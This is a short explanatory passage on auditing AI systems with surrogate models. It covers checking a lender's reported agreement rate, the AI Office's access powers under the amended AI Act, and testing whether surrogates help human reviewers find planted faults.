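A reviewer needs to know who built the surrogate because someone with a stake in the result can choose one that makes the target look better than it is. An independent builder would be better, but a reviewer with access to the target can also repeat the test of how often the two models agree. If she runs 400 new applications through both and they agree on only 88%, she has good reason to reject the 95% that the lender reported for similar applications.

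Such checks require access to the AI system. The amended AI Act allows the AI Office, the EU body that supervises some AI systems directly, to order companies to give it access to those systems and explain them. The Office can also appoint independent experts and auditors to help. These powers would let a regulator commission its own surrogate, or test the company's surrogate on inputs the company hasn't seen.

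The table does not show whether the surrogate helps people find faults. A test in which human reviewers look for planted faults could measure that, and it would also provide the kind of evidence Green wants agencies to collect before they rely on human oversight.
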